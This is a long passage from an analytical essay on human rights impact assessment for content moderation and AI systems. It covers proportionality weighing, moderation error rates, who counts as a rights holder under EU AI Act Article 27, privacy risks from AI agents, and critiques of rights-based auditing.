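Expression prevails, and the network should leave the account open. The two sides differ only in certainty, so the outcome depends on the strength of the police evidence. If the police produced messages that proved a plan to attack, the certainty on the safety side would rise to 1 and the result would fall to 1, which is a tie. The result would also be a tie if the network gave safety an abstract weight of 4 because lives were at stake.

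A milder measure changes the result more. If the network hid only the families' names, the interference with expression might fall to 1. The top line would then be 2 and the result ½, so the network should hide the names. This assumes that hiding the names would protect the families as much as closing the account would. If local people could easily guess who the families were, hiding the names would prevent less harm. If the value for the harm prevented fell from 4 to 2, the result would be 1 again.

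Some results depend on the choice of scale. On Alexy's scale of 1, 2 and 4, a light but certain interference with expression ties with a serious danger to safety for which the evidence is very thin, if their abstract weights are equal: 1 ÷ (4 × ¼) = 1. If the grades were 1, 2 and 3, the result would be 1.33 and expression would take priority. If they were 1, 3 and 9, it would be 0.44 and safety would take priority. Alexy's steps grow because an interference with a right becomes disproportionately harder to justify as it becomes more severe. That reason supports growing steps but does not show that each grade should be exactly double the last. The legal scholar Thomas Riehm objects that the construction of the scale is not transparent.

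### What the weighing can hide

According to *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, some critics object that balancing gives rights too little force, and others that it gives them too much. The Greek constitutional scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis thought it gave them too little. In "Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?" (2009), he argued that talk of weights makes a moral judgement look like a neutral measurement. Free speech and personal safety have no common unit, so a judge who says that one outweighs the other has made a moral choice, and she can avoid defending it by describing it as weighing.

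Tsakyrakis was also concerned about which interests courts weigh. In the *Otto-Preminger-Institut* case, the European Court of Human Rights accepted Austria's seizure of a satirical film that offended Catholics in Tyrol. The court weighed the film-makers' freedom of expression against the religious feelings of the local population. Tsakyrakis argued that it should first have settled whether anyone has a right to be protected from such offence, because without that right there is nothing to weigh against freedom of expression.

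Alexy had already answered a similar charge from Jürgen Habermas, who wrote that weighing is either arbitrary or follows habit without reflection. Alexy compares the formula to a logical deduction. If murderers get life imprisonment and someone has committed murder, then that person must get life imprisonment. Logic does not establish whether killing a sleeping person counts as murder, so lawyers have to argue about that, but the deduction is still useful because it shows which premises they need to defend. In the same way, the formula shows that a judge must defend her view of how serious each interference is, as the constitutional court did in the *Titanic* case when it explained why "cripple" was humiliating.

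This answers the charge of arbitrariness well. In the journalist's case, a critic could see that the result depended on the ½ and ask the police for their evidence. It answers the complaint about *Otto-Preminger-Institut* less well, because someone can fill in the formula conscientiously for an interest that should never have been included. The earlier stages of the legal test offer some protection against this if the auditor takes them seriously and identifies an actual right before assigning numbers. Companies will still be tempted to publish the ratio without the arguments.

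### Choosing between errors

All these methods suit a decision about one post. The Board received 658 public comments on the two gender identity videos, but a moderator may have a minute for each post and software a fraction of a second. In *Governing Online Speech*, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2021) argues that networks and regulators have to consider whole systems. She calls the older approach "posts-as-trumps" because it focused on the speaker's interest in a single post, and she thinks two principles have replaced it. Proportionality means considering other people's interests as well as the speaker's, and probability means accepting that enforcement will always involve mistakes and deciding which to prefer.

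Her main example is Facebook's ban on advertisements for medical face masks in March 2020, which was meant to stop people profiting from the pandemic. A month later, the *New York Times* reported that the automated system was obstructing volunteers who sewed masks for medical workers. *BuzzFeed* found that scammers' advertisements were still getting through. The ban may have been reasonable in principle, but its effect on people's rights depended on how often the system made each of these errors, neither of which an auditor would have found by reading only the rule.

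Similarly, in its decision on explicit images, the Oversight Board was willing to presume that AI-generated sexual images of real people lacked consent, even though this meant Meta would occasionally remove an image that the person shown had agreed to. It rejected the same presumption for intimate images in general, because Meta would have removed too many images that were allowed.

An example with invented figures shows why both decisions can be right. Suppose that 98 of every 100 sexual AI images of real people lack consent, but only 5 of every 100 ordinary nude photographs do. If the network removes 100 of the AI images, it makes 2 mistakes. To remove 98 non-consensual photographs by the same method, it would have to take down 1,960 photographs, and 1,862 of those removals would be mistakes, or 19 for every correct one. The harm to each victim may be just as grave in both cases, but preventing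 it requires far more mistaken removals for photographs than for AI images.

The least intrusive measure can therefore be a better classifier or a faster appeal, as well as a label or a narrower rule. In the earlier example, a stricter threshold removed about 21 more harmless posts for each extra harmful one. Before adopting such a threshold, a network should show that it could not achieve the same protection with fewer mistakes.

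*Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, a response to a later article by Douek, questions her account of the older scholarship as preoccupied with individual cases. Whichever account is right, an auditor needs both error rates and individual cases. Error rates show how a policy affects millions of people, but they don't help the person whose post was removed. Individual cases show why mistakes happen and whether the network corrects them.

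Douek wants companies to be much more open about their error rates, so that people can argue about which errors they would rather accept. A speaker and a potential victim may well disagree. Douek thinks that most questions about rules for online speech have no single right answer, and that public acceptance of the rules will therefore depend heavily on how companies make them.

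## Who belongs on the list of rights holders, and who draws it up

Before a company can publish error rates, someone has to decide whose losses to count. If an auditor leaves a group off the list of rights holders, the audit will not measure what happens to that group, however careful the later steps are. People disagree about whether companies, whole communities and people who never used the service belong on the list, and about whether an auditor should draw it up alone.

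### Does the company have rights of its own?

Prabhakaran and colleagues leave platform owners off the list for their example because nothing in it threatens the owners' human rights. Kernell and Veiberg (2020), in *Cross-Cutting*, a guide to engagement from the Danish Institute for Human Rights, give a more general reason to leave organisations off. People have human rights because they are human, so a trade union or religious institution has none, although it can speak for people who do. By the same reasoning, a company has none either. The UN Human Rights Committee likewise treats the rights in the ICCPR as belonging to individuals. If a state closes a newspaper, the company that owns it cannot complain to the Committee, but its journalists can complain that the closure violated their own freedom of expression.

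EU law gives companies more, because Article 16 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises the freedom to conduct a business, and companies can rely on it in court. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, shows how this freedom can be weighed against other people's rights. It amended the EU's AI Act to ban AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. According to the preamble, the ban restricts both free expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but this is justified by the rights of the people depicted and by the narrowness of the ban, which does not cover cartoonish pictures. A company whose system could foreseeably produce such images, but is not meant to, needs only "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

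In the United States, the companies claim a right to free speech. Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 limiting how large platforms could moderate content. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to the lower courts for a fuller analysis, but the majority wrote that a platform is expressing itself when it applies its own standards to choose what appears in a feed such as Facebook's. The majority did not decide whether this is also true of a feed that only responds to what users do, without any standards about content. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform makes an expressive choice at all if it tells a large language model to remove "hateful" content and leaves the model to determine what counts as hateful. Courts may have to decide that question now that Meta is handing much of its moderation to LLMs.

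Adding the company to the list changes an audit in different ways, depending on what the auditor is examining.

| Situation | Company off the list | Company on the list |
|---|---|---|
| A state orders a network to carry every lawful political post | The auditor weighs speakers' expression against the safety of the people they target | The order also restricts the company's expression, and the state must justify that too |
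| The network deletes a user's lawful post | The company must justify the deletion to the user | The company can reply that deleting the post was its own expression |
| More human reviewers would prevent wrongful removals | The cost affects what the company can reasonably do | The cost interferes with the company's right, and the auditor weighs it against users' rights |

Adding the company to the list seems right in the first situation, because a government that can dictate what a network shows also has power over the network's users. In the other two, adding the company would weaken the audit. The First Amendment restrains governments, so *Moody* does not determine what a network owes the people whose posts it deletes. And if every expense counted as interfering with a right, a company could object on human rights grounds to almost any safeguard. The UN Guiding Principles already allow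 for a small forum that cannot afford a review team, because the means a company uses to respect rights can vary with its size.

It therefore makes sense to include the company when auditing a law but not when auditing the company's own conduct. Its employees, however, have rights of their own. If a government threatens to arrest a network's local staff unless the network deletes a post, their liberty is at risk, and an auditor who worked only from the five roles would miss them. Someone who runs a small forum alone also keeps her personal right to free expression, even though she is a platform owner.

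Evidence could settle part of this dispute. Design documents and tests could show whether a feed applies standards that people at the company chose or only predicts clicks, which bears on the question the Supreme Court left open. No measurement can show whether a company can hold human rights, but two teams could audit the same policy, one with the company on its list of rights holders and one without. If both teams made the same recommendations, auditors could leave that question to philosophers and constitutional lawyers.

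### Communities

Prabhakaran and colleagues say that a rights holder can be one person, a set of people, a subgroup or a community. For a group such as deaf users, each member can lose a post or suffer abuse, and an auditor can add up what happens to them. An indigenous people can also hold rights as a people, not only as individuals. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), which is not a treaty, recognises their right to control their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge (Article 31) and their right to take part in decisions that affect them, through representatives they choose themselves (Article 18). Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that auditors may need this declaration as well as the UDHR when a system affects indigenous people.

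Suppose a visitor films two dancers, with their consent, at a ceremony that a community reserves for its own members, and posts the video. If only individuals count as referents, both have agreed, so nobody's privacy is at risk. If the community has a right over its heritage, it is also a referent, and it has not agreed. The same problem would arise if a company trained a speech model on recordings of elders who had each signed a consent form.

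The auditor then has to find out who can speak for the community. Kernell and Veiberg advise working through its own representative institutions, and putting indigenous experts or people who know the local context on the assessment team. A community may have several of these institutions. The New Zealand Human Rights Commission's *AI and Digital Technologies* (2026) mentions three levels of Māori kin group alongside individuals: whānau (extended families), hapū (clans) and iwi (tribes). A clan and the tribe it belongs to might give different answers about the same recording.

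A community's rights can also conflict with a member's. A young woman might post part of the ceremony to protest against her exclusion from it, and she still has a right to freedom of expression even if the elders object. An auditor who spoke only to the elders might never hear of her. Members of a group often disagree, as Kernell and Veiberg point out, and some of them, such as women with disabilities, have experiences that the rest do not share. The safest course is to list the community and its dissenting members separately.

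### Children

Children have rights to speech, information and privacy, as adults do. Under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, they also have a right to express their views on matters that affect them and to have adults give those views due weight, according to the child's age and maturity. The committee that oversees the Convention consulted 709 children in 28 countries before applying the Convention to digital services in General Comment No. 25 (2021). The committee wants states to require companies to assess their effects on children's rights and publish the results.

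A child can write a post, receive it, see it or be its subject, so children do not need a sixth role. Listing children separately still prompts the auditor to look for different risks in each role. Kernell and Veiberg mention bullying, in-game purchases, and the collection of sensitive data from children who do not understand what they are agreeing to.

Protecting children can restrict their other rights. A social network that bars everyone under 16 will spare some of them abuse, but it may also cut off a gay 15-year-old from the only people he can talk to. The UN committee relies on the idea that children's capacities develop, so a limit that suits a seven-year-old may be unjustified for a teenager. An auditor who listed "children" as a single group would find it hard to make that distinction.

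Parents often speak for their children, and with a toddler there may be no alternative. But the committee lists parents who share photographs of their children among the threats to children's privacy. An auditor who consulted only the parent in such a case would be asking the person whose conduct is at issue. Kernell and Veiberg also say that relatives may consider a product harmful when the person using it values it. They recommend working with experts in child participation and involving the child, with support if necessary.

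### People who never used the service

Kernell and Veiberg warn that treating a system's users as the rights holders can leave out the people it affects most. Companies may be tempted to do this because users are inexpensive to survey. A social network can also harm people whose pictures others upload or whose lives others discuss. With software for automated decisions, the users and the people at risk may be entirely different. For example, a bank uses a credit-scoring system to make decisions that affect applicants.

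The neighbour in the parking dispute might not have an account. If so, he could not see the post properly, and a report button that worked only for users would not help him. His absence would also distort the company's statistics, because a count of user complaints would show no problem. A complaint form open to everyone would help him, and the company could use it to learn how many of the people it harms are not its customers.

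Kernell and Veiberg limit the list of rights holders to people whom the system harms or could harm. Without a limit, the list might never end, since almost anybody might appear in a photograph or in training data. They recommend placing each group on a grid according to its influence over the product and the product's effect on it. Groups with little influence and a lot at stake, such as the neighbour, get special attention. A large advertiser would be in the opposite corner, with a lot of influence and little at stake.

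A social network could measure how many of the people at risk a survey of its users would miss. It could take a sample of 1,000 posts that exposed someone's home address and check how many of the people exposed had accounts. If 990 did, a user survey would cover nearly everyone at risk in this way. If only 600 did, the survey would miss 40 per cent of them, even if every user responded.

### The case for asking the people affected

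Advocates of participation think that an auditor is badly placed to draw up the list alone, because some harms are hard to recognise from outside. Kernell and Veiberg give the example of online hate speech against human rights defenders, which may be in code that only someone who knows the local language and politics would notice. An auditor without that knowledge would not realise that the defenders were being targeted. Kernell and Veiberg also imagine a recruitment tool in which men see no problem, perhaps because it has helped them, while women find that it discriminates.

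The other main argument for consulting rights holders would hold even if auditors knew everything. A company may consult its customers because it wants their business, but a rights holder has a claim on the company. In Prabhakaran and colleagues' view, being a rights holder therefore gives people authority that being a consumer or stakeholder does not. Principle 18 of the UN Guiding Principles calls for "meaningful consultation" between companies and the people they may affect. Where direct consultation is impossible, the commentary suggests alternatives such as consulting independent experts and human rights defenders.

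Practitioners build this into their vocabulary. According to BSR, people generally expect a human rights *impact* assessment to include direct engagement with those affected, whereas a "human rights assessment" may not. Kernell and Veiberg regard participation as a prerequisite for assessing impacts as opposed to risks, and they want it at every stage. The steps are roughly these:

1. The team identifies the people affected and asks each of them who else it should talk to. This method, called snowballing, helps it to reach marginalised groups.
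2. It explains the system in plain language. People cannot say how a recommender system might harm them if they don't know what it does, and the explanation may take considerable time.
3. It interviews people where they feel safe, mostly without company staff present. It may need to interview women separately and keep workers anonymous.
4. It translates what people say into rights. If a moderator says that he no longer sleeps, the team should recognise a possible harm to his health without expecting him to cite an article.
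5. It uses people's own accounts to judge how severe the harms are, and works with them on ways to prevent or remedy these harms.
6. It reports the results back and involves the participants in checking whether the company acted.

Kernell and Veiberg want engagement to begin before launch, when it can still change the product. Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law go further in *Mandating Human Rights Impacts Assessments in the AI Act*, a paper written while the EU was drafting the Act. They want people from marginalised communities to help set the priorities and definitions of an assessment, and to help decide whether to use the AI system at all. This would transfer power to those communities, whereas a company that only asks people about risks can still launch the system over their objections.

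Some evidence suggests that engagement finds harms that other methods overlook. *"I Wouldn't Say Offensive but..."* (Vinitha Gadiraju and colleagues, 2023) reports on 19 focus groups in which 56 people with disabilities questioned a chatbot about disability and annotated its answers. The participants rarely found an answer blatantly offensive or toxic. They objected instead to subtler stereotypes, such as stories in which disabled people exist to inspire others or an able-bodied person rescues them. A toxicity score would probably have missed most of these stereotypes, but a good desk researcher might have found them, because disabled writers had been criticising them for years.

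In the Oversight Board's case on explicit AI images, an Indian victims' organisation had never heard of Meta's rule, which nobody could have learned from reading the rule itself. But this finding revealed a risk to a group the Board already knew was in danger. A case in which interviews revealed a group that a documented desk study had missed would be stronger evidence for using interviews to draw up the list of rights holders.

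### Cost, representation, danger and cover

Engagement is slow and expensive, particularly when a product reaches a hundred countries. Remote interviews reduce the cost, but the people with the worst internet access, who may be the most vulnerable, are the first to drop out. *Digital Turn of Value Chain Due Diligence Regulation* (Eller and Duval, 2026) examines commercial tools that companies use to check their supply chains. Some of these tools consult people remotely, while others use algorithms to predict their concerns. Prediction may be useful for deciding where to send interviewers. If it replaces interviews, however, the company never hears from the people affected, which is the purpose of engagement. Eller and Duval also associate this use of prediction with surveillance. A better way to save money is to reserve long interviews for groups with little influence and a lot at stake.

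Participants may also be unrepresentative. An organisation for LGBTI people, for example, may consist almost entirely of young gay men. Kernell and Veiberg warn that a politician, charity or community leader who claims to speak for a group may have a private interest in the project. They advise checking how much contact a representative has with the group and speaking to several organisations.

A panel chosen at random would probably miss a small group. If the group makes up 1 per cent of the population, a random panel of 30 has only a 26 per cent chance of including even one member (1 − 0.99³⁰), and it would take about 300 people to raise the chance to 95 per cent. Seeking out members of the group takes much less work. They need not be a representative sample, because one credible account is enough to put a risk on the list. To establish how common the harm is, the auditor needs a proper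 sample or the company's own data.

For some people, taking part is dangerous. A government that is buying surveillance software may punish people who criticise the purchase, and a worker who speaks up may lose his job. Kernell and Veiberg recommend protecting interview schedules and notes as well as names, and using encrypted channels. When the danger is too great, the team can talk to a proxy, someone who knows the group's experience but does not belong to it. For the woman hiding from a violent former partner, this might be the staff of a shelter, who could explain how abusers find people without identifying any resident. Proxies miss things too, but a second-hand account is better than exposing her.

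The hardest objection to answer is that a company can use consultation as cover. It can hold workshops, put photographs of them in a report and still launch the product unchanged. Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law accept that assessments can become "performative", and call for public results and outside oversight. Kernell and Veiberg add that the assessment team should have full control over the interviews and report any disagreements. They would still let company staff attend some sessions, because hearing directly from affected people may move staff to act when a written report would not.

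These safeguards depend on what companies publish, which is very little. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*, 38 per cent of major technology companies publish ethical principles for AI, but none of them disclose the results of their human rights impact assessments. Outsiders therefore cannot compare what participants said with what the company did. Until they can, people who have taken part in several fruitless consultations have good reason to refuse another.

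A trial could test whether engagement produces better lists. One team would assess a product using only documents, and another would use documents and interviews. A year later, an independent reviewer would compare both lists with actual complaints and incidents, including complaints from non-users. BIICL's *No walkovers*, which concerns assessments carried out with AI tools, recommends similar checks: whether assessors identified impacts correctly, how often they missed impacts or wrongly included them, and what rights holders complained about. The reviewer should also record which findings changed the product, because even an accurate list doesn't protect people if the company ignores it.

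If interviews added nothing, the argument that affected people know more would be much weaker, but the argument that they are entitled to a say would still hold. Similarly, a defendant is entitled to speak in court even if the judge could guess what she will say.

### The list that EU law requires

The EU has made some organisations put such a list in writing. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, they must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use certain high-risk systems. The duty falls on public bodies, on private organisations that provide public services, and on companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Each of them must describe:

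- how it will use the system, for how long and how often
- the categories of people and groups likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how humans will oversee the system
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

The organisation then notifies a supervisory authority of the results. It does not have to consult anyone on its list, although the Act's preamble suggests that it could involve their representatives.

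None of this applies yet. The Digital Omnibus moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, cites delays in preparing technical standards as one of the reasons. Systems already on the market by the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An insurer that keeps using an old pricing model unchanged may therefore never have to write a list of rights holders for it.

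The Omnibus also lets an organisation refer to its data protection impact assessment where it already meets one of the duties in Article 27. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of nine civil society groups, describes this as a sensible way to avoid duplication but also a possible shortcut. A data protection assessment focuses on people whose data the system processes, and in practice often on security. A school might use one to list the pupils whose applications its software ranks, and overlook families who never applied because the online form was too difficult. Strictly, the school would not have met its duty, because the law permits cross-references only for what the earlier assessment covers. But someone has to notice the gap, and the EU's AI Office could help by including in its planned template a question about people whose data the system does not hold.

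Article 27 almost certainly does not cover ordinary content moderation or recommendation. It applies to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the recommender systems of the largest social networks, but the final Act left them out. Annex III does include systems for targeting job advertisements and for influencing how people vote, so a feed designed for either purpose could be high-risk. Even then, a typical social network would not have to do the assessment, because it is neither a public body nor a provider of public services.

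The Omnibus gives the AI Office the power to supervise AI systems built into very large platforms and enforce the AI Act against them, but it does not make the platforms' moderation software high-risk. Those platforms must still assess risks to fundamental rights under the Digital Services Act, which covers moderation and recommendation. The preamble to the Digital Services Act encourages platforms to involve groups that their services could affect, but neither that Act nor the AI Act gives those groups a right to be heard.

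### Why AI agents make lists go out of date

An organisation covered by Article 27 must update its assessment if it considers that something in the assessment has changed. This may happen often with AI agents, which act on a person's behalf instead of only answering questions. Yang (2026), in *Evolving Human Rights Due Diligence and Impact Assessments*, reports a discussion of the problem at the Global Network Initiative, a membership organisation concerned with technology, privacy and free expression. One speaker, Marlena Wisniak of ECNL, argued that agents complicate any system of privacy based on consent. A person may at first agree to let an agent use her data, but the agreement may not cover everything the agent later does with it.

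Suppose a woman asks an agent to book her haircuts. At first, the list of people affected might contain only her and the salon's staff. Once she connects her email so the agent can find free times, everyone who has ever written to her belongs on the list, including a friend who mentioned an illness. If the agent remembers what it reads, it can combine that message with others from months later. If it passes part of the task to another company's agent, the friend's details may reach a firm that neither woman has heard of. The friend never agreed to any of this, and the first woman agreed only to have the agent help with her haircuts.

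Agents can also infer things that nobody told them. Yang cites research in which language models inferred location, income and sex from real Reddit profiles with up to 85 per cent accuracy, even when the profiles were anonymised. The friend could therefore be at risk even if she never named her illness in writing. She would also find it hard to learn which agent had made the inference or to challenge it, which weakens her right to a remedy.

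AI agents have too many uses for one list of rights holders to cover. Wisniak recommended assessing agents by specific use and sector, and singled out policing and immigration enforcement, where the most autonomous uses tend to target the people least able to resist. For example, a single automated process might predict whom to target, match their faces or fingerprints, and manage their cases. If an auditor listed only "users and third parties" for a general-purpose agent, the list would technically include a migrant facing deportation but wouldn't identify the danger to her.

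ECNL concludes that due diligence has to continue throughout a system's life. No company can repeat a full round of interviews after every software update, so it needs a rule for when to review the list. Sensible triggers would be a new tool, a longer memory, a new kind of use, or permission to delegate to other agents. A company could also regularly sample its agents' logs, with proper privacy protection, and check whether the people whose data the agents handled fall into the categories on its list. The case for constant review currently rests on how agents work and on expert judgment. Repeatedly finding people the list did not cover would confirm the need for constant review, but if a year of samples turned up almost none, the company could safely review the list less often.

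## The case against auditing by individual rights

A company can use a list of rights holders only to record harms to someone on it, however often it updates the list. Some critics argue that many of the worst effects of social networks do not happen to anyone in particular. Others say that human rights are Western, too vague to settle hard cases, or concerned only with humans. Auditors can meet some of these objections by adding to their work, but other objections, if correct, are reasons not to do the audit at all.

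### Harms that nobody can claim

Most large social networks ban sexual content. *Rethinking rights in social media governance* (Griffin, 2023) uses these bans to show how companies can cause harm together even though none of them clearly violates anyone's rights. A user who can't post a nude on one network loses little, and the company can defend its ban as a proportionate way to protect children and appeal to a wide audience. But when almost every large network has the same ban, adults have trouble finding advice about sexual health, queer subcultures have less room to express themselves, and museums can't post pictures of nudes from their own collections. An auditor who examined each network separately might well find no violation on any of them.

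Public trust raises a similar problem. Suppose a steady supply of false stories on a social network makes people in a town trust their newspaper, their doctors and one another less. Everyone is worse off, but no resident has lost anything that belonged to her alone, so it is hard to say whose rights the network has failed to uphold.

Griffin also thinks that a focus on individual rights leads to weak remedies. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users detailed rights to appeal against moderation decisions. A user can argue that the network misapplied its rule, but not that the rule is unreasonable or that the software is biased. People who would have read a removed post cannot appeal. The people who use such rights may also not be those who need them most. In Germany, users can sue a network for wrongly removing a post. Griffin cites an analysis of the case law which found that most of the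 people who sued were right-wing men whose posts had been removed as hate speech.

Part of the answer is that an auditor, unlike a court, doesn't need a claimant and can work from totals. Griffin mentions job advertisements that fewer women than men see. Suppose 100,000 women and 100,000 equally qualified men are looking for work, and a network shows an advertisement to 40 per cent of the women and 60 per cent of the men. If one viewer in a thousand gets a job, employers hire 40 women and 60 men. If the network had shown the advertisement to half of each group, employers would have hired ten more women. None of the 60,000 women who never saw the advertisement can prove that she would have been one of the ten, but the auditor can tell from the two percentages alone that women were at a disadvantage.

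Totals can also reveal problems in moderation that no single appeal would expose. According to internal documents leaked in 2021, criticism of white people or men made up about 90 per cent of the posts that Facebook's software removed as hateful.

The bans on sexual content need a different solution because no company's own data will show their combined effect. Someone, probably a regulator, has to audit the networks together. Human rights law offers some support for this. As Douek explains in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation* (2021), a restriction on speech needs a stronger justification when people have few other channels to use. So the tenth network to ban sexual content needs a better reason than the first did. This holds the tenth network to a stricter standard than its rivals for the same ban, but it lets an auditor take the whole industry into account.

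Courts have also used rights to protect shared goods. In *Animal Defenders International* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights let the United Kingdom keep its ban on political advertising on television and radio, which stops wealthy advertisers from dominating public debate. Griffin replies that the ruling only permits such a ban. She says it doesn't help a government decide whether to have one, or whether the ban makes much sense in a country where four people control three-quarters of newspaper circulation. She seems right. An auditor who wants to know whether a network is damaging public debate needs an account of what healthy debate looks like, and a list of rights provides only part of that account.

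### A floor without a ceiling

In a related criticism, the historian Samuel Moyn argues in *Not Enough* (2018) that human rights set a minimum below which nobody should fall, but no limit on how far the rich may rise above everyone else. He imagines a modern version of the rich king Croesus, who owns everything but meets all his subjects' basic needs and respects their freedoms. Such a world could be extremely unequal without violating anyone's human rights.

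A social network could pay its moderators decently, remove threats within minutes and hear every appeal, while its founder kept nearly all the profit and decided alone what two billion people could post. A human rights auditor would find little to object to. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes rights to fair pay and a share in the benefits of science, but neither limits how much more the founder may have than a moderator.

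Prabhakaran and colleagues largely concede the point, accepting that some goods are hard to express as rights. They borrow Henry Shue's phrase "morality of the depths" for the especially important claims that rights do cover. On their view, an AI system must respect human rights to be ethical, but that is not sufficient. Moyn's title, *Not Enough*, suggests much the same. His criticism is therefore a reason to add to the audit a separate account of who profits from the system, who bears its burdens and who controls it.

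Griffin also objects that talk of rights pushes other criticism aside, a problem that an extra chapter would not solve. Under the Digital Services Act, for example, researchers who request data from a large platform must show that their work concerns one of the "systemic risks" in the Act. Risks to fundamental rights are the broadest category, so a researcher interested in media ownership has a reason to write about rights instead. A company that avoids obvious violations can also present itself as a responsible owner of the public square, and people may stop questioning its ownership.

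If this is right, it defeats the purpose of the audit, and a better audit would make things worse because it would be more convincing. Griffin admits that the effect is difficult to demonstrate. It would be serious if regulators asked fewer questions about market power after a company published a favourable audit. In the meantime, auditors can reduce the danger by stating prominently what they did not examine.

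The American legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw answered an earlier version of this objection. She agreed that rights are easy to manipulate and can make an unjust society look legitimate. But she pointed out that critics had not offered subordinated groups a better strategy, and that a group with little power can gain a lot by holding a state to values it already claims to hold. Griffin takes this seriously and wants campaigners to keep using rights where they help, while developing more openly political arguments about who should run social networks, and for whom.

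### Are human rights Western?

Many people doubt that human rights are universal. The UN had only 58 members in 1948, when most of Africa and much of Asia were under colonial rule. Forty-eight states voted for the Universal Declaration and eight abstained, including Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the Soviet Union. Britain and France voted for it while governing millions of people who had no say in the vote. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that Western states and organisations have since used human rights for strategic ends. Someone in Nairobi might understandably distrust a Californian company that hires American consultants to assess her rights.

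Tech Policy Press' *A Third-World Critique of the Human Rights-Based Approach to Content Moderation* applies the objection to social networks. It argues that moderation systems based on human rights law have blind spots in places where life is mainly communal, and calls for an African approach that emphasises collective rights and duties.

One reply comes from the American political scientist Jack Donnelly, who defends what he calls the "relative universality" of human rights. He argues that modern states and markets now threaten people's dignity in similar ways almost everywhere, and that human rights are a widely accepted response to those threats. He accepts that for most of history no culture had human rights, including those of the West. People can agree on a right in general while interpreting and applying it differently.

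Douek cites a content moderation case in which a woman in India reported a photograph of herself in a swimming pool with a man. Both were fully clothed, but someone had harassed her by sending the picture to her family and employer, who would consider her behaviour unacceptable. A moderator who looked only for nudity would have seen nothing wrong. The woman has the same right to privacy as anyone else, but moderators need local knowledge to recognise that the photograph violates it.

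The history of human rights is also less Western than the objection implies. The political scientist Kathryn Sikkink, whom Prabhakaran and colleagues quote, stresses that people from the global South demanded international protection of human rights and helped build the institutions that enforce it. The countries of the Americas, most of them Latin American, adopted their own declaration of rights several months before the UN did. Hansa Mehta, the Indian delegate, objected to the words "all men" in the draft of the Universal Declaration, which is why Article 1 refers to "all human beings". African and Asian states led the campaign for the 1965 convention against racial discrimination, adopted a year before the ICCPR.

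None of this proves that the rights are good ones, and diplomats do not always speak for their people. It matters more that people outside the West keep claiming these rights, often against their own governments. In 2020 the Thai government ordered Facebook to block a group that criticised the king, which is a crime in Thailand. A million people had joined the group without needing Americans to persuade them. Facebook blocked it in Thailand but said it would challenge the order, citing human rights law.

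The proposal for an African approach need not reject human rights either. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights (1981) already contains rights that belong to whole peoples, along with duties that individuals owe to their families, their communities and the state. An auditor working in Kenya could use it alongside the Universal Declaration. This would be risky, because one of the duties is not to compromise the security of the state, and a government could easily accuse its critics of breaching it. The auditor would have to ask who gets to define each duty.

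The charge of imperialism would defeat a global human rights audit if the people it was meant to protect generally rejected the rights it applied, but the evidence suggests that they do not. The objection does justify more work on local context and more auditors who come from the places they assess.

### Can human rights law decide a hard case?

Lawyers also worry that human rights law is so open to interpretation that a company can use it to defend almost anything. Dvoskin (2019), in *Why International Human Rights Law Cannot Replace Content Moderation*, gives the example of software that checks posts before they appear. The EU's highest court has held that such filters are sometimes lawful and may even be required, but the American Convention on Human Rights, which binds much of Latin America, forbids prior restraint of speech. Dvoskin concludes that Article 19 of the ICCPR is compatible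 with both positions, so a social network can't use it to choose between them.

Douek's example is Holocaust denial. In 1996 the UN Human Rights Committee found that France had not breached the ICCPR by convicting an academic who denied the Holocaust. In 2011 the Committee wrote that laws penalising opinions about historical facts were incompatible with the treaty. Facebook left Holocaust denial up for years, and could have cited the 2011 text to justify doing so. It banned Holocaust denial in October 2020, after a campaign that made the issue one of its main demands. The company could defend that decision too, by citing the 1996 case or by pointing out that deleting a post is much milder than prosecuting its author. Public pressure seems to have influenced the outcome more than the law did.

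A good test, suggested by Douek, is whether consulting human rights law would make a company's lawyer feel compelled to adopt a policy the company would not have adopted anyway. If the answer is usually no, the company gets the prestige of international law while changing very little about its policies. Douek calls this an "unearned legitimacy dividend", and some evidence supports the charge. Facebook said it looked to human rights standards for guidance, but researchers who observed its staff writing rules did not see them refer to any concrete human rights norm. EFF, a founding member of the Global Network Initiative, resigned in 2013 after Edward Snowden's disclosures revealed that the initiative's checks on member companies had missed how much data some of them were passing to the US government.

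The law does rule some things out, however. Suppose a network is considering four ways to deal with Holocaust denial:

- delete it under a secret rule
- suspend everyone who quotes a denier, including historians who do so to refute him
- publish a ban and let users appeal
- leave it up with a label and stop recommending it

Human rights law rules out the first option because it fails the requirement of legality, and the second because it is disproportionate. The other two are both defensible, and the law does not settle which of them to choose.

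Douek would answer that clear rules and proportionate penalties are common to many legal systems, so a company deserves no special credit for following the UN's version. That is a good point about the company, but it gives an auditor little reason to use a different test.

In *International human rights law in content moderation and the risks of 'misdiagnosing'*, a response to Douek, Dvoskin and Griffin, Di Stefano (2025) argues that rights can adapt because they are open-ended. The drafters of the European Convention on Human Rights did not have global warming in mind in 1950, but in 2024 the European Court of Human Rights interpreted the right to private and family life as requiring states to mitigate climate change. Di Stefano also thinks a company takes a real risk when it makes a public commitment, because others can then hold it to that commitment. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), the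 UK Supreme Court held that a parent company may owe a duty of care to people harmed by its subsidiary if it has published standards and claimed to supervise compliance with them.

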